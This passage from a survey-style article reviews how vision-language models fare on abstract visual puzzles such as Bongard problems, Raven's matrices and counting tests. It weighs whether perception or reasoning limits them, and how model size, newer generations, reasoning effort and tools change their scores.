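| People, average | not tested | 47 |

Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because guessing would sort half the drawings correctly but would almost never produce the right rule. As a rough correction, suppose a model knows where a share *k* of the drawings belong and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus one. This gives 55% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude, well above the shares of rules they found, 24% and 44%.

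The models had trouble with both steps. Even when given the rule, Claude put about one drawing in six on the wrong side, and it failed to find the rule in more than half of the problems. The second result doesn't measure reasoning alone, because a model that misreads one drawing in six will misread at least one of the twelve drawings in most problems, and one misreading can rule out the correct rule.

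Problem 75 is better evidence than problem 46 of a failure to find the rule. Its rule is that a triangle sits on the concave side of an arc. Models did about as well as people, or better, on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes, so they could recognize both features. But the model that was supposed to suggest rules never suggested this combination. In problem 46, the rule is that a triangle lies on top of a circle, and Langenfeld and colleagues think the models fail there because they have trouble perceiving the drawings.

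The programs in the table's last two model rows helped with precision. The model proposed up to 12 candidate rules and wrote short Python programs to test them against the drawings. Problem 11, for example, separates elongated shapes from compact ones. The compact shapes are rounder, but the exact cutoff is hard to guess, so an automatic search chose the threshold that best separated the labeled drawings. Programs did better than Claude's own judgment on spatial rules (79.2% against 74.4%) and worse on rules about number (75.6% against 87.8%). Counting the relevant parts often requires dividing each drawing differently, which is hard to write as one program.

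Some of the models' success could be memory, because the problems and their solutions have been public for decades. Langenfeld and colleagues checked this by swapping the two sides, and sorting accuracy barely changed. This check is weak because a model that remembers "triangles against quadrilaterals" can still use that rule after a swap, and the sorting task supplies the rule anyway. Memory would help most when the model has to state the rule itself, and they did not test that task with swapped sides.

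*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) uses a task that falls between these two, in which the model picks the right rule from a list. It turns 54 problems based on Bongard's abstract rules, such as whether arrows point in the same or different directions, into 5,400 new ones with realistic generated pictures. InternVL2.5-78B, the best of four open models, picked the right rule 91% of the time from two options but only 57% of the time from 16. LLaVA-Next, a model with 110 billion parameters, scored 19% with 16 options, where guessing would give about 6%. Recognizing a rule is easier than finding one, so these scores probably overstate how often the models could have found the rule unaided.

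### Assuming perfect perception

If perception were the only problem, models should do well when matrices are presented as exact symbols. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I-RAVEN-X* by giving language models each panel as a list of numbers for properties such as size and color. On ordinary 3 × 3 matrices with one object per cell, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.6% and DeepSeek R1 solved 80.6%.

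Those scores are much higher than the ones for images. On the same one-object layout in the test by Haznitrama and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 each got 25%. That layout had only 20 image puzzles, so the scores are rough, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of about 60 points.

Camposampiero and colleagues then made the matrices harder by lengthening each row from three panels to ten and extending the range of values from 10 to 1,000. The reasoning models o3-mini and R1 still scored 81.0% and 82.8%. GPT-4, which did not reason at length before answering, still scored 76.6% overall, but its score on the properties that followed an arithmetic rule fell from 73.6% to 8.4%.

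One test reintroduces imperfect perception. It adds ten irrelevant properties to each panel, comparable to background patterns in a picture. It also replaces each relevant value with a set of possible values and their probabilities, with as little as 51% on the correct one.

| Input to the model | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten irrelevant properties added | 69.8% | 77.0% |
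| Blurred values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Separately, these changes cost o3-mini 11 and 5 points. Together they cost it 64, leaving it close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Even in the blurred version, the correct value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could have recovered the original puzzle by keeping the most likely value of each property. The collapse therefore seems to come from how the models handled the information, although Camposampiero and colleagues note that the more complicated prompts could also be to blame. If vision-language models represent figures in a similarly noisy form, their errors may come from slightly uncertain perception combined with reasoning that can't cope with uncertainty, and looking for one broken step would miss the cause.

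### Comparing a model's answer with its own image vectors

*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) checks whether a model's vision encoder already separates the two sides of a puzzle, whereas the tests so far change the input. Its puzzles follow Bongard's format but use photographs and everyday concepts, such as the top of a snow-covered mountain. The model sees six photographs that fit the concept and six that don't, and has to classify a new one.

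The check takes three steps.

1. Average the encoder's vectors for each photograph to get one vector per photograph.
2. Average the six vectors on each side to get two prototypes, *c*₊ for the photographs that fit and *c*₋ for the others.
3. Assign the new photograph, with vector *v*, to the side whose prototype points in the more similar direction. It fits the concept if cos(*v*, *c*₊) > cos(*v*, *c*₋).

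This procedure uses no language model and does no reasoning. Vompa and colleagues call its accuracy the linear separability ceiling, although a good model can exceed it. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 59.0%, far below its ceiling of 84.0%. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 93.6%, above its ceiling of 86.8%, and people scored 91.0%.

Vompa and colleagues attribute the problem to the language model component. To test this, they left Phi's parameters unchanged and trained only a few extra vectors placed after the prompt, which cannot affect how the model encodes the images. Phi's accuracy rose to 94.2%. Retraining the vision encoder as well as the language model gave no further gain. On a harder set of puzzles about people's interactions with objects, the extra vectors raised accuracy only from 52.1% to 63.2%, and reaching 78.6% required changing Phi's own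 parameters.

However, the size of Phi's original gap depends heavily on the prompt. Phi scored 59.0% when the prompt mixed images and text but, without any training, scored 79.4% when the prompt grouped all the images by category at the end. Most of the 25-point gap therefore reflects trouble keeping track of which of 13 images belongs to which side, rather than a failure to see the images or reason about a rule.

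The method also provides little evidence about abstract figures. It measures which group a photograph resembles overall, which is enough for a category like snowy mountains. But a drawing with a horizontal neck and one with a vertical neck may look alike in every other respect, so an average over the whole drawing could easily hide the difference. When comparing squiggles, Shahgir and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the tokens that covered each shape.

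### Scores on newer tests

Most of the experiments above use models from 2024 and 2025. Tests with newer models measure overall accuracy on mixtures of puzzles, so they are less useful for explaining why models fail but more useful for showing how much they have improved. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of fluid-intelligence puzzles. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tests 21 models on IQ-style puzzles, 788 of them with abstract figures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning.

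*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) compiles scores on two older benchmarks. VisualPuzzles has 1,168 questions that need little specialized knowledge. VisuLogic has 1,000 questions about properties such as the number, position and style of figures, and they are designed to be hard to solve from a verbal description.

| Test | Score published | Best general model | Its score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
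| Fluid-intelligence puzzles | February 2026 | Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 82.7% |
| Raven's matrices as images | March 2026 | Qwen3-VL-235B | 49% | 81% |
| IQ-style abstract puzzles | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | higher |
| Intuitive visual reasoning | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| VisualPuzzles | November 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| VisuLogic | November 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.8% | 51.4% |

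Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matches the median person on VisualPuzzles, but it scored only 41.3% on the IQ-style abstract puzzles, where Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0% and 17 older models averaged 26.8%. How close a model seems to human performance can therefore depend on the benchmark. On VisuLogic, GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%, just behind Gemini, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.6%. People find VisuLogic hard, so a small gap between models and people there means less than it would on a test people find easy.

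Scores on VisualPuzzles also vary widely by question type. Jin and colleagues break down the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model that scored 61.6% overall. It beat the median person on deductive questions (83.5% against 80%) but was far behind on spatial ones (47.6% against 90%). On inductive questions, which ask for a rule, it scored 38.8%, and the median person scored only 50%.

Recent models usually infer simple rules correctly. Jin and colleagues also report scores on PuzzleVQA, a set of 2,000 questions, generated from 20 templates, about patterns of numbers, colors, shapes and sizes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 85.2% right and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 86.3%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

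Training can also improve models' scores. Li, Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on puzzles like those in their test, while also training it to predict a representation of the correct answer's picture. It scored 63.8% on fluid intelligence, about twice as high as any general model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.1% after ordinary training on the same puzzles, so the prediction objective may account for only part of the improvement. The training and test puzzles come from the same kinds of collections, so the gain may not extend to new kinds of rules.

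### Is perception the bottleneck?

Many researchers think models reason well enough and fail mainly because they misread the figures. The evidence for this includes models' strong results on symbolic matrices, GPT-5's 35-point gain when it received phrases instead of photographs, and its near-random scores on simple orientation rules. Another view is that models also fail to find or apply rules when they have read the figures correctly. The Bongard problem with the triangle and arc supports this view, as do GPT-5's errors on text puzzles and the sharp drop in reasoning models' scores on blurred symbols.

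Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of failure on the same questions. They selected 209 puzzles made from realistic images that a person could describe completely in words without giving away the rule. Each model had to describe the puzzle before answering it, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the description was correct by comparing it with a verified one. Accuracy then splits into two parts:

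accuracy = P(description right) × P(answer right | description right) + P(description wrong) × P(answer right | description wrong)

Suppose a model describes 80% of the puzzles correctly. If it solves 90% of those and 30% of the puzzles it describes incorrectly, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. The 22% it fails to solve consists of 8% that it described correctly and 14% that it described incorrectly.

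The strongest models still gave wrong answers to about 9% to 12% of the correctly described puzzles. Those errors look like failures of reasoning, but the judge agreed with human annotators only 92.8% of the time, so some of the descriptions it accepted probably contained mistakes. Giving models the verified description raised accuracy but did not eliminate errors. For the strongest models, reasoning errors seem real but fairly rare on puzzles that can be described in words.

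The researchers had to leave out rotation and 3D puzzles, where perception should matter most, because no description would capture them.

Jin and colleagues' method reduces the model's visual work. The model can crop the image, measure colors and find connected regions of one color, then list the puzzle's contents in a structured format. A program without access to the image solves the puzzle from that list. The method raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 61.6% to 75.0% on VisualPuzzles and from 35.5% to 49.1% on VisuLogic. The table shows some of the VisuLogic categories.

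| Type of question | Without help | With tools and a program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 34.0% | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Position | 38.2% | 68.4% | 71.1% |
| Spatial (such as folding) | 37.7% | 39.8% | 52.7% |

The gain on quantity questions could come from better counting, since a tool that finds connected regions is close to a counting tool, or equally from a program that tests possible rules without making mistakes. The method changes both counting and rule testing at once, so the gain doesn't favor either explanation. Performance on spatial questions barely improved, perhaps because a list of colored regions describes a folded shape poorly.

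*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes the strongest claim that perception is the main problem. It studies ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules by acting, and attributes most failures to misunderstanding what is on the screen rather than to poor planning. The researchers graded different ways of presenting the opening frames of two games on a 28-point scale. Their original text-heavy encoding earned 3 points, and a much shorter briefing earned 25. The briefing's advantage seems to come partly from ordinary programs that computed spatial facts, such as that one icon matches the goal symbol when rotated a quarter turn and resized.

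But the 28 points also cover identifying the goal and planning how to win, which most people would call reasoning. A program that reports that one icon matches another after a rotation has already found part of the rule. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on these games suggests that the strongest model can handle both steps when the figures are made of discrete cells.

The same difficulty affects every attempt to separate seeing from reasoning in these puzzles. In a Raven's matrix, the candidate properties are few and known in advance, so someone can list them for a model. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models also do relatively well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player uses feedback to discover whether the hidden rule is color, shape or number. More models reached the human range on this test than on the study's other two tests.

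In a Bongard problem, finding the rule largely means deciding which features to look at. People don't usually describe a shape by the direction of its neck until they suspect that the neck matters, so a description written before the rule is known will probably leave it out, and a description that includes it gives away most of the answer. Perception and rule-finding are separate steps only when the puzzle's writer has already chosen the features.

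## Do larger and newer models do better?

Scores on many of these tests have risen since 2024. Developers can raise them by building a model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by releasing a new generation with different training data and often a different design, or by letting a finished model reason for longer or use tools. A leading model of 2026 usually differs from one of 2024 in all three respects, so a higher score doesn't show which change produced it. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so most evidence on size comes from open models released in several sizes.

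### More parameters in the same family

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, argue that a model's size hardly matters for basic vision. Their benchmark has ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each, and most of them need little knowledge. The tasks include counting the fingers on a hand that may have too many, reading a clock, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines, and following a path through a spiral maze. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.3.

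The open models scored far lower, and the larger ones scored only slightly higher than the smaller ones. In this table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Scores, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4B), 38.6 (8B), 36.3 (30B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4B), 30.3 (8B), 34.1 (14B), 33.8 (38B) |
| LLaVA-Next | 23.8 (8B), 30.1 (72B), 29.8 (110B) |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this the "scaling law paradox". They suggest that a more powerful language model component reasons too much about simple visual tasks and produces plausible details that aren't in the image.

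The differences are too small to need that explanation. If a model gets about 37% of 500 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 500), or 2.2 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 3 points. Qwen3-VL's 2.3-point drop from 8B to 30B is about a dozen questions and could easily be chance, as could its rise from 4B to 8B. The largest gain in the table, 6.3 points from the 8B to the 72B LLaVA-Next model, is only a little more than twice its standard error.

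The 30B Qwen model is almost certainly a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, list the 30B model of this family with 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 4B model uses for each token. Sorted by active parameters, the three models score 36.3, 34.3 and 38.6, which isn't a clear trend either.

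*KidVis* may also be too hard for these models, which would hide any effect of size. The weakest ones scored about 24 or 25, which is what guessing among four options would give. If the questions have four options, a model would score 38.6 by knowing 18% of the answers and guessing the rest.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Room 2.0*, compared four Qwen3-VL models, from 2B to 32B, that use all their parameters for every token. Each model answered six questions about each of 350 Reddit images, half about what the image shows and half about its meaning, such as an emotion, a joke or a cause. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 80% to 84% on questions about what the image shows and from 65% to 75% on questions about its meaning. The researchers conclude that perception has reached a structural bottleneck while understanding still benefits from size.

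The contrast is smaller when measured by errors, which fell by a fifth on the perception questions and by somewhat less than a third on the others. The perception questions are also mostly about familiar objects and scenes, so the result is weak evidence about dots or squiggles.

In 2024, *Visual Reasoning Requires Rethinking Vision-Language Beyond Scaling* introduced UniBench, a collection of more than 50 benchmarks, and used it to test nearly 60 models. Larger models and training sets improved many abilities but helped little with reasoning or with relations between objects. The best models also had trouble counting and recognizing digits, which much simpler networks can do. These were CLIP-style models, which match images with captions instead of writing answers, so the results concern the size of encoders and their training sets. The largest training set had 12.8 billion samples.

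### Where the smaller model wins

"Inverse scaling" means that performance gets worse as models get larger. To look for it, Saxena and colleagues had 19 open models from four families answer 29,386 questions each, with reasoning switched off. The questions came from eight widely used benchmarks that sort them into categories. Within each category, the researchers compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family:

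net advantage of the smaller model = questions only the smaller model got right − questions only the larger model got right

One category has 150 questions that ask which piece completes a picture. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84% on it, and the 30B model scored 60%. Only the 4B model was right on 45 of the questions, and only the 30B model was right on 9, so the 4B model had a net advantage of 36. The researchers counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the net advantage was at least 5.

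They found 375 cases among 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of the comparisons. In 133 of the 375 cases, the smaller model's lead was significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests. Those 133 cases are 1.3% of all comparisons, and a test at this level can flag up to 5% of comparisons between equally good models. The number of cases is therefore poor evidence that greater size hurts performance. However, the strongest individual cases can't be due to chance. Questions that require combining several views of a scene also produced reversals in all four families.

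Mixtures of experts explain only some of the reversals. Qwen3-VL-4B also beat the 32B model, which uses all its parameters, by 22 points on the picture-completion questions. 193 reversals remained after every mixture of experts was excluded. But when Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one had a net advantage of 5 or more in 9 of 666 comparisons. A very large increase in size almost always helps or makes little difference, but a moderate increase can lower accuracy on a particular skill.

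Reversals were most common on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, where they occurred in 14.4% of comparisons, against 2.3% for university-level questions. Saxena and colleagues also point out reversals that the developers of Qwen3-VL had published without comment. On CountBench, a set of web images with up to ten objects each, accuracy fell from 88.4% for the 2B model to 84.9% for the 4B model and 80.5% for the 8B model.

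Larger models did worse on web images, but El-Shangiti and colleagues found the opposite with synthetic images, where the 8B model did better than the 2B model. The tests can't both be measuring a single general ability to count. A model can guess the number of objects in a web image from the kind of scene, which could help a small model do well without counting but doesn't explain why the larger models did worse.

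On BlindTest, the 2024 test with touching circles and crossing lines, the developers report scores of 87.0% for the 32B model and 80.4% for a 235B mixture of experts. The 235B model has only 22 billion active parameters, fewer than the 32B model, so whether the larger model did better depends on whether size means total or active parameters. Both models beat the best score in the original study.

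Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in all 375 cases to reason step by step. The smaller model's median net advantage fell from 8 questions to zero. The advantage stayed at 5 or more questions in 96 cases and reversed in 101. The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller models had answered correctly at first.

Some of this shrinkage would probably have happened without any reasoning. The researchers had selected the cases because the gap was large, and gaps selected this way are partly due to chance, which a second run won't repeat. The smaller model also lost accuracy in 251 of the cases, so the gap often narrowed because that model got worse. The reversals that remained were concentrated in visual tasks, with about 42% of cases persisting in BLINK compared with 8% in the main set of university-level questions. Reasoning in words seems to help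 a larger model use its knowledge more than it helps the model interpret images.

### What more parameters can't remove

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tried to separate the errors that a larger model can fix from those it can't. They tested 26 open models from the Qwen and InternVL families on four benchmarks of high-resolution photographs. The language model components had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers also resized each image to several widths, so that the number of visual tokens varied. They then fitted this formula to the share of wrong answers:

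error = floor + A / N^α + B / R^β

*N* is the number of parameters in the language model component and *R* is the number of visual tokens. The floor is the error that remains however large *N* and *R* become. *A* and *B* set the size of the other two terms, and α and β set how quickly those terms shrink.

Suppose that on some benchmark the floor is 15%, the language term 20% and the visual-token term 10%, for a total error of 45%. For the Qwen models, the median α was 0.59, so doubling the language model component multiplies its term by 2^−0.59, or 0.66. The error falls to 38%, then to 34% after another doubling. However large the language model component gets, the error stays above 25%, because the other two terms don't depend on its size. Gains are slower for the InternVL models, whose median α of 0.19 means each doubling removes only 12% of the language term.

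The formula adds the two terms. If it multiplied them, a large enough language model component could make up for a shortage of visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a multiplied version, and its squared error was 53% higher. This is good evidence that language capacity can't replace visual information in photographs full of small details. The formula's predictions typically miss by about 4 points.

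The researchers also averaged each model series' accuracy on each question over all model and image sizes. The average was below 20% for 31% of these question-series pairs, above 90% for 20% of them, and in between for the rest. As computation increased from the lowest level to the highest, the probability that models gave to the correct option rose by 0.24 for the middle group and by only 0.01 for the lowest group.

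Zhao and colleagues describe the lowest group as questions that stay wrong at every size, which is a slight exaggeration because a model could still get up to a fifth of its attempts right. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models must often be choosing the same wrong answer. That could come from a shared misreading, a bias toward certain options, or a mistake in the answer key. More parameters would not fix a mistake in the answer key, which is not the models' fault.

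The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in the fitted floors, and the type of scene explained 8%. For reading text and identifying objects, the floor was close to zero in most types of scene. The floor averaged 15.5% for questions that the benchmarks label reasoning and 7.3% for those they label perception.

This seems to conflict with *Visual Room 2.0*, where perception gained least from size. But the two studies label skills differently. Zhao and colleagues' reasoning questions are about details and relations in complicated photographs, while the corresponding questions in *Visual Room 2.0* are often about emotion and humor, which models can learn about from text. Whether a larger model helps seems to depend on how much of the task can be learned from text, which labels like "perception" and "reasoning" don't reliably indicate.

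With a fixed budget, using a larger language model component means using fewer visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues show that a growing budget should go mainly to the resource whose error term shrinks more slowly, because the other term soon becomes small. With the median exponents for the Qwen models, the best use of a tenfold budget is to make the language model component about 1.9 times as large and use about 8.8 times as many visual tokens.

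For InternVL, the formula leads to the opposite recommendation, but on weaker grounds. These models cut an image into tiles, and enlarging the image from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions. A small image is stretched to fill the same tiles, so it produces just as many tokens, but they contain less detail. The formula counts tokens, so it doesn't account for this loss.

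All 26 models answered with a single letter, without reasoning, so the estimated floors may not apply to models that reason at length or use tools.

### Why the language model component can help, and why it often doesn't

Developers often build several sizes of a vision-language model by attaching different language models to the same or a similar vision encoder. A larger language model cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. For example, if an encoder blurs small dots so badly that images of 23 and 24 dots produce identical visual tokens, and both images are equally common, the language model can be right at most half the time, whether it has one billion parameters or a hundred billion.

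Information theory states the limit in general form. If the question itself gives no clue to the number, then

I(count; answer) ≤ I(count; visual tokens)

where I(*x*; *y*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing *y* reduces uncertainty about *x*. The answer can't contain more information about the count than the tokens did. More parameters can only help the model use what is already there.

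On simple images, small models can already have much of the information they need but not use it, so a better language model component could improve their answers. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, InternVL3-8B did far better than InternVL3-1B, which has the same type of encoder. In the tests by Shahgir and colleagues, the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-2B separated most squiggles even though its answers were close to guessing.

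The gains from model size seem to level off quickly. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B had almost the same counting range on plain dots. One plausible reason is that the extra parameters in a larger language component are trained mostly on text, which never rewards adding up dots spread over many visual tokens. Training on the task also helped far more than size on the squiggles, where the trained 2B model easily outscored the untrained 8B model.

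Comparisons within a family don't completely isolate the effect of the language model, because larger versions may also have a different encoder, training data or training recipe, as Saxena and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both warn. A clean test would train several sizes with the same encoder and data, which Saxena and colleagues leave to future work.

### Newer generations

New generations have brought larger gains than size alone. On *KidVis*, GPT-4o scored 40.1 and GPT-5 scored 67.3, a difference of about nine standard errors. Part of the gain may come from reasoning, since GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not. GPT-5 gained 36 points on telling fine details apart but only 19 on visual tracking, the group of tasks that includes tracing paths, where it scored 48.0 and the children scored 95.8.

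Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six leading systems in September 2026, each at its strongest reasoning setting that suited the task. The table shows three of their 34 scores, with the systems in order of release.

| System | Release in 2026 | Visual counting | Visual logic | Fine-grained discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 78.5 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
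| Claude Fable 5 | June | 69.6 | 61.3 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 74.0 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 76.1 | 57.6 | 77.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.7 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| People | | 94.0 | 87.0 | 96.5 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best score in all three columns, but its lead varies. In visual logic it is 13.6 points ahead of the next system and 5.9 behind people. In counting it is only 2.4 points ahead of the next system and 11.3 behind people, and it makes almost three times as many errors as they do. Release dates are a poor guide to counting scores across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the oldest system in the table, counted better than three of the newer ones.

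Rasheed and colleagues list the 55 benchmarks they used but don't say which ones make up each score, so it isn't clear exactly what these scores measure. Two of the benchmarks, PixMo-Count and CountQA, are devoted to counting, and others, such as BlindTest and the altered images from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, include counting questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.5 here but was right on 92% of the PixMo-Count photographs that Jia and colleagues used, so its score here probably includes results on harder images.

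The benchmarks for visual logic probably include VisualPuzzles, but they must also include at least one that people find easier, because the median person scores 75.0% on VisualPuzzles and the human score in the table is 87.0. That one may be *Baby Vision*, which is on the list and on which adults score 94.1%. The human scores come from the benchmarks' own publications, so people and models may not have answered under the same conditions.

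A good score on this mixture doesn't guarantee good counting in cluttered scenes. *ActiveVision*, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes five tasks that involve counting regions, loops or matching shapes. Six leading models from the first half of 2026 answered 13 of 150 such questions correctly, while people answered about 24 in 25 correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.5 on the mixture but got at most 3 of 25 *ActiveVision* counting questions right. Neither study reports a score for GPT-6 Astra on these tasks.

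### More reasoning and tools

Rasheed and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort brought it up to the level of specialized systems in 2D spatial reasoning and in locating objects in 3D, but helped less on some perception and visual reasoning tasks where the model was already strong. The highest settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for a small improvement.

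In smaller models, long reasoning has sometimes failed to improve vision. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL with "thinking" versions that write out long chains of thought. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on the perception questions changed by +1.6, −5.3, −0.4 and −2.4 points. On the questions about meaning, no change exceeded 2 points. In the dot tests, by contrast, switching reasoning off shortened the counting range of two models. Recognizing an object in an ordinary photograph requires much less reasoning than counting dots.

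Tools were better value for GPT-6 Astra. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved its counting because it could first point to each object and then count the points. In the comparisons with and without tools, using them added only 4% to 20% to the cost.

The benefit depends on the model. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on a harder subset of their images with 13 setups, including tags, a reference grid, cropping and a way to erase tags. Its direct answers were exactly right 32.2% of the time, and the best setup reached 35.7%. Cropping alone lowered accuracy to 25.2%, and a scripted procedure that split the image into tiles lowered it to 6.3%. Every setup had a larger average error than direct answering. Allowing ten steps instead of six didn't help.

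Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved with the same kinds of tools. It was right 25.2% of the time when answering directly and 45.5% of the time with tags and a reference grid. Its average error did not increase, and the tools took an average of 2.4 calls to the model per image. Flash-Lite also points more accurately than Qwen3-VL-32B, so a tool that relies on pointing gets more accurate locations from it.

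A model that can't point well can use a specialized program instead. Rasheed and colleagues describe setups in which a segmentation model outlines each object in an image and the vision-language model uses the outlines to count the objects. Because the segmentation model separates the objects, a higher score from the combination doesn't show that the vision-language model has become better at separating them.
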